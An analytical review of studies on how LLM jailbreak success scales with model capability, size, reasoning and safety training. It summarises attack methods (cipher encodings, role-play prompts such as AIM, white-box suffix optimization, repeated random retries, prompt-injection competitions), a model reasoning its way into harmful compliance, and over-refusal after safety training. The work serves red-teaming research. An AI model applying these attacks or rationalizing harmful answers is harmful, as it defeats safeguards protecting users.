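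With no extra text added, the models stayed safe every time when the request was stated outright, but only 52% to 60% of the time on average when they had to infer it. In documents of 64,000 tokens, the averages were 95% for a stated request and 40% to 45% for an inferred one. Fu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the highest harmfulness score, so incomplete answers counted as safe. The difference in refusals may therefore be larger than the difference in these percentages.

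Poor understanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, since the models accurately pieced together harmless tasks that Fu and colleagues had split up in the same way. But poor understanding may have protected some models. On the hardest type of inference, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed safe 9% of the time without extra text and 36% of the time in the longest document, possibly because it could no longer work out the request.

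Asking the models to reason more improved their refusals, especially with long documents and harder inferences. Their chains of thought suggest that they recognized harmful intent more often. Fu and colleagues still found unsafe answers at higher levels of reasoning.

### Reasoning skill or safety training?

More reasoning made OpenAI's o1 models more robust in many tests but made Qwen3 more likely to give harmful answers. In the study by Ri and colleagues, the only model that refused more with reasoning on was gpt-oss-20b, also from OpenAI. The most plausible explanation is that reasoning makes a model safer when its developer has taught it to use reasoning for that purpose. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) gives this view some support, reporting that extra computation adds more robustness to models that training has already made robust and that model size doesn't explain the pattern.

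On this account, skill protects a model only in combination with safety training. Tests that turn reasoning on and off with the same weights can't prove this, because the developer may have trained the model on more examples of refusal in one mode than in the other. Switching modes would then change the coverage of safety training as well as the model's skill.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 3 has an ordinary version and a reasoning version, both built on the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Latif and colleagues found that the reasoning version gave harmful answers more often, to 7.6% of requests in one collection and 15.3% in another, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for the ordinary version. The two versions also had different training data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause.

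Training in mathematics or programming can weaken a model's safety even if the data contain nothing harmful. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that models trained this way sometimes use their reasoning to justify answering a harmful request, for example by assuming that the user has an innocent purpose. In contrast, o1 used its reasoning to refuse the coded request.

A small amount of safety training can undo some of this damage without removing the skill. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, and found that 15.4% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. After they trained it on 30 prompts, half of them harmless, the rate fell to 9.9%, while its score on 200 mathematics problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. They ran the training only once, and they used the same judge for training and testing, so the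 improvement may be smaller under another judge.

The effect of safety training also depends on the model that receives it. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues built a set of 1,000 examples that teach reasoning models to think through safety policies. When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on this set, harmful compliance fell from 87% to 41%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6% to 46%. Training gpt-oss-20b on the same set raised harmful compliance from 27% to 72% and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 45% to 15%. The new examples may have displaced some of the caution that OpenAI had trained into gpt-oss-20b.

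## Trends fitted across many models

A change in vulnerability between two releases, or across a few sizes of one model, can have many explanations. With dozens of models, researchers can fit a curve and see how much of the variation it explains. The published trends differ even in direction, largely because the teams chose different attacks.

### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) studies jailbreaks in which one language model red-teams another, meaning it attacks the other to find its weaknesses. The attacker writes prompts meant to persuade the target to answer harmful requests, much as a human tester would. The study covers four attacks of this kind, 29 target models and more than 500 pairs of attacker and target. The paper's latest version replaces "Laws" in the title with the more cautious "Trends".

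More capable models were better attackers, but their success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers also tended to do better if they scored well on the social-science questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. This may be because these attacks depend on understanding people as well as on general ability.

Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap using the two models' MMLU-Pro scores:

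*capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)*

The logit of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of a right answer. It stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 90% to 95%, which halves a model's errors, counts for almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

The fitted curve is S-shaped:

*attack success rate = σ(k × gap + b)*

σ is the same function as in the multilingual model above. The constant *k* sets how steep the curve is, and *b* sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. For the median line in the study, *k* is 1.73 and *b* is −0.79.

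Suppose the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%. The logits of these scores are 0.41 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.98. The predicted success rate is σ(1.73 × −0.98 − 0.79), or about 8%. If the two models swap roles, the gap becomes 0.98 and the predicted rate rises to 71%. If both models have the same score, it is 31%.

These figures are only a rough guide to any particular model. When Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each target, most had a positive *b*, which means an equally capable attacker would succeed more than half the time. The fits were weaker for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the more capable targets.

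Capability accounts for most of the differences in vulnerability between targets. After the researchers excluded four early Llama models, the fit explained 83% of the variation in target vulnerability (R² = 0.83).

Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, studied the same kind of contest, comparing models by parameter count. They ran more than 6,000 exchanges between models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. The replies tended to be more harmful when the attacker was larger relative to the target.

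### Will human attackers lose ground?

If the attacker's ability stays fixed while targets improve, the gap shrinks and then turns negative. Panfilov and colleagues therefore forecast that human testers may become ineffective against future models. They give human attackers a score of 89.8%, and the table applies the median line to an attacker with that score and to a weaker one.

| Target's score | Success of an attacker scoring 89.8% | Success of an attacker scoring 60% |
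|---|---|---|
| 70% | 82% | 17% |
| 80% | 64% | 8% |
| 90% | 30% | 2% |
| 95% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 2% | 0.1% |

The forecast assumes that an exam score measures a person's skill at persuasion, which is doubtful. People can also use AI models to help them write attacks, in which case their ability isn't fixed.

The exam is also a problem because the best models score above 90%, which leaves so few errors that a handful of faulty questions can change the result. If a model that deserved 98% scored only 95%, the forecast for human attackers would be 11% instead of 2%.

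Two public competitions offer a rough check on the forecast, because people wrote the attacks and the attacks were tried on many models. Both tested AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make an agent break its instructions, so they are not direct tests of jailbreaks. In the later competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), capability correlated only weakly with attack success across 13 models (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the true relationship could be anywhere from strongly negative to slightly positive.

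*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with 22 models and 1.8 million attempts. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, with many exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

The trends in both competitions run in the direction that Panfilov and colleagues predict, but capability explained much less of the variation than in their study. Human attackers may vary more than language models running four set procedures. Participants could also move between models and reuse what had worked, so the effort behind the attacks varied by model.

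### Attacks that don't need a clever attacker

The capability gap should matter most when the attacker has to outwit the target. It should matter less for ciphers, because a short program can encode a request equally well whoever runs it. Even bijection learning, which uses a new random code each time, doesn't require the attacker to argue or improvise.

For a scripted attack like this, the attacker's score is effectively constant, so the curve would predict that success always falls as the target improves. But Base64 attacks worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because they require the target to read Base64, and only GPT-4 could.

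Others can copy an attack without the skill it took to invent it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) makes a similar point about computation. It counts all the arithmetic an attack involves, and notes that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using none. The paper argues that such an attack has limited value, since developers will probably patch their newer models against it.

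A scripted attack may show two trends, neither of which depends on the attacker's exam score. Its success may rise as target models become more capable, until they can follow the script, and then fall in later releases as developers learn about the attack.

### The four Llama models that didn't fit

The four early Llama models that Panfilov and colleagues excluded were far more robust than their capability predicted. Leaving them out makes the trend in the other models easier to see, but it also raises the R². A reader predicting a new model's vulnerability doesn't know whether it will be another exception.

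The most likely explanation is unusually thorough safety training. If so, a developer can make a fairly weak model resist much stronger attackers. The curve would then describe models with typical safety training for their time. The other targets may lie close to it partly because companies that build more capable models also tend to spend more on safety.

The robustness of one of the four, Llama 3 8B, also depended on the kind of attack. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a white-box attack on open models, which uses the target's weights to optimize a short string of text added to the request and needs no persuasion. The attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B after an average of 1.93 rounds of optimization, one of the lowest figures among 40 models, compared with 33.91 for the older Llama 2 13B.

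### Model size within families

*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced the test set of the same name, used four kinds of attack to compare model sizes within six families, with models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It found no correlation between size and robustness within families, but substantial differences between families. It concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

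Requests for copyrighted text were an exception, and succeeded more often on the largest models. A model can only reproduce a passage from a book if it has memorized it, and large models memorize more. For its other requests, *HarmBench* counted any attempt to comply as a success, however poor. In terms of the U × C × Q model, only the copyright score depended much on competence. How success rates change with model size can therefore depend on which requests are tested, as well as which attacks.

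The classification experiments by Howe and colleagues covered a much wider range of model sizes, up to about 12 billion parameters in the Pythia family and 14 billion in Qwen2.5. Their attacks added machine-optimized strings to text to make the models misclassify it, so they could measure success without having to judge what counts as a harmful answer.

The effect of size varied from task to task. When the models had to judge whether a film review was positive, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. When they had to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference. On the spam task, as described earlier, a larger model could be easier to fool than a smaller one.

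Howe and colleagues got a clearer result in their one test with harmful requests, where each larger chat version of Qwen2.5 was more robust than the smaller ones. Unlike the classifiers, these models had been through the developer's safety training, and the researchers think the larger ones learned more from it.

For each model, the test included only the requests it refused before the attack. The smallest model refused 56% of requests, and the largest refused 98%. The requests that the smallest model refused were probably the most blatant ones, which should have made it look more robust than it was. Larger models' true advantage on this test may therefore be greater than reported.

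### How attack and defense scale with computation

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on successful attacks, in rounds of 1,000 examples. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. The larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall, because each round required more of it. Those that started out more robust remained so, but the gap did not widen.

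Training only against random strings, a weak attack, made the small models somewhat more resistant to a much stronger attack, lowering its success rate from above 95% to below 75%. The larger models gained little from the same training.

The team calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a defender has used a given amount on training. Plotted against the defender's computation on logarithmic axes, the attacker's rose with a slope below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their computation. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who quadruples their training computation forces the attacker only to double theirs.

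Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favor, however. If that continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, since attackers had the advantage at every model size in the study.

The result is harder to apply to chatbots. It compares the compute needed to attack one piece of text with the compute needed to train the whole model. A real attacker may find one prompt and share it with thousands of people, so each use takes very little compute. A defender may also train against the wrong attack, and the slope was even less favorable when the attack was new to the model.

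### Cost is not the same as success

The white-box study by Xiu and colleagues shows why researchers should report cost and success separately. They attacked 40 open models from 12 families, each with the same 100 harmful requests, and set no limit on the number of rounds. Every request eventually succeeded on every model, but the larger models usually took longer. These are the results for Qwen2.5:

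| Parameters | Mean rounds | Median rounds | Most rounds for any request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.95 | 1 | 22 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.21 | 2 | 61 |
| 3 billion | 4.21 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 8.03 | 5.5 | 40 |
| 14 billion | 17.36 | 14 | 87 |
| 32 billion | 55.61 | 27 | 276 |

The mean number of rounds rose about 29-fold while the model grew 64-fold, so each doubling in size raised the mean by roughly 75%. Each round also takes more computation on a larger model. If computation per round is proportional to size, attacking the largest model took around 1,800 times as much computation as attacking the smallest.

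Model size made no difference to whether the attack eventually succeeded, but the measured success rate depends on when the attacker stops. A researcher who stopped after 27 rounds would have reported 100% success on the smallest model and about 50% on the largest, and might have concluded that scale makes models safe.

The trend in the number of rounds also has large exceptions. Qwen3-32B took an average of 11.28 rounds, about a fifth as many as Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B took only 6.14, although DeepSeek made it by further training a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The target that took the most rounds was gpt-oss-20b, at 64.96. Among the three 32B models, which were trained differently, the average varied about ninefold, so training seems to matter here as well.

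A single request that took 926 rounds accounts for most of the similar gap in means between another pair in the study, the base and reinforcement-learning versions of MiMo-7B. The base version had a mean of 5.33 rounds and a median of 1, while the reinforcement-learning version had a mean of 16.90 and a median of 2. The average number of rounds an attack takes can depend heavily on one or two requests that take unusually long.

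Xiu and colleagues judged success with a score very similar to the one that guided their attack, so another judge might not agree that every attempt succeeded. The method also needs the model's weights, so the results do not show how hard it would be to attack a commercial model through a chat window.

### What happens over many attempts

An attacker without access to the weights can keep retrying a request with small random changes to the prompt. Researchers have looked for a law that uses the results of the first hundred attempts to predict success after thousands. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports a power law on most models, which would make the share of requests still unanswered after *N* attempts proportional to *N*^(−ν), with a fixed exponent ν.

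In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli disputed that the exponent is fixed. He tested open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 10,000 altered versions of each request. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a test set contains only three requests. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success on the first request, 1% on the second and 0.1% on the third.

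| Attempts | Average share still unanswered | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | |
| 100 | 42% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.0015% | 3.9 |

Attempts succeed on the easy requests first, so progress slows as harder ones make up more of what is left. Over a short range, progress on such a mix of easy and hard requests can look like a power law. After 1,000 attempts, almost nothing is left except the hardest request. The chance that every attempt on it has failed shrinks by the same proportion with each further attempt, which is exponential decay and much faster than any power law.

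The Kempner Institute's *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports a change from polynomial to exponential behavior in real data, and attributes it to attacks that push the model harder towards unsafe answers. Biroli argues that the finite test set can also produce such a change. In his data, random subsets of the requests followed the general curve until the hardest request in each subset dominated the result, which happened later in larger subsets. His explanation fits those results well, but it doesn't rule out that stronger attacks sometimes change the curve.

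Biroli's alternative assumes that the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts. When fitted to the first 100 attempts on two Qwen2.5 models, his formula predicted the results up to 10,000 attempts more accurately than a power law did.

The number of attempts per request can change which of two models looks safer. If requests vary widely in difficulty on one model, an attacker will quickly succeed with the easy ones but may never succeed with the hardest. If requests are all moderately difficult on the other model, it will resist more of them at first, but the attacker will eventually succeed with almost all of them. A study with ten attempts per request and a study with 10,000 could therefore rank the two models in opposite orders, even if both are correct.

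Biroli's argument about the curve's shape is more reliable than any single jailbreak rate he reports. In a blind human check of one model's replies, only 14% of those his main judge had marked as jailbreaks were harmful, but the pattern persisted under a stricter judge and when two judges had to agree. He also chose the strength of the random changes separately for each model, so the results are unsuitable for measuring the effect of model size.

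### How the choice of attacks sets the direction

The average trend over a set of attacks is the average of their separate trends, so a set made up mostly of persuasion attacks will tend to show stronger models resisting better, and one made up mostly of ciphers may show the reverse.

In the 2023 results of Wei and colleagues, changing one of three attacks reverses the trend between two models. The average success rate of AIM, Evil Confidant and Base64 falls from 55% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 36% on GPT-4. With ROT13 in place of Evil Confidant and the same harmful requests, the average rises from 35% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 42% on GPT-4.

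Even attacks of the same general type can rank models differently. In tests by Xiu and colleagues, one older white-box attack succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 27% of requests to Vicuna 7B, while an improved version of it succeeded on 15% and 89%, respectively. *HarmBench* reports that every attack it tested did badly on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. A ranking of models by average success therefore depends on which attacks are included.

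Attacks taken from earlier papers have the same bias as the popular role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues used, since both became known because they worked on the models of the time. Developers also read those papers, which makes a decline on newer models even more likely.

Scoring each model by its most successful attack avoids averaging but introduces another bias. An attacker has more ways to succeed against a model that can read more codes, so the highest success rate may rise with capability even if most individual attacks become weaker. It will also be higher for the models that researchers spent longest attacking.

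Panfilov and colleagues asked how well human-like attackers will do against stronger targets, and their choice suits that question. Their negative trend is good evidence about persuasion, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how a stronger model will respond to a request in a code that only it can read.

### A test that could separate capability from safety training

None of these studies varies capability and safety training independently. A better experiment would start with five sizes of one model family, all pretrained on the same data and not yet safety-trained. It would also include a copy of the largest model saved partway through pretraining, which would be the same size as the finished model but less capable.

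The researchers would then train three copies of each of the six models, each on a different amount of the same safety data, producing 18 models. They would attack each one with persuasion from a single fixed attacker, requests written in a randomly generated code, and long prompts full of harmful examples. They would have to choose the attacks, the judge and the number of attempts before seeing any results.

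For each attack separately, they could fit:

*logit(success rate) = a + b × capability + c × training + d × capability × training*

"Training" is the amount of safety training, measured from its middle level, so *b* is the effect of capability at that level. The last term measures whether more capable models gain more from the same examples. If they do, *d* is negative, as the work of Howe and colleagues suggests it will be.

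For persuasion, a clearly negative *b* would mean that capability protects models even when their safety training is the same. If *b* were close to zero, the better safety training of stronger models would probably explain more of the curve from Panfilov and colleagues than capability does. For the random code, success could rise and then fall as capability increases, so a straight-line effect might be too simple. The researchers would need to add a squared capability term. They would also need to report the decoding rate to calculate compliance among the requests each model understood.

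They would also need harmless requests in every format, to detect blanket refusal. Models given the same examples may not learn equally from them, so a second analysis should compare models that refuse equally often in plain English. If attacks still succeeded less often on more capable models in that comparison, capability would have to do more than help models learn to refuse plain-English requests.

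Outside researchers could run this on small open models, but only the companies that own the leading models could repeat it on those, because it requires a copy of each model from before safety training.
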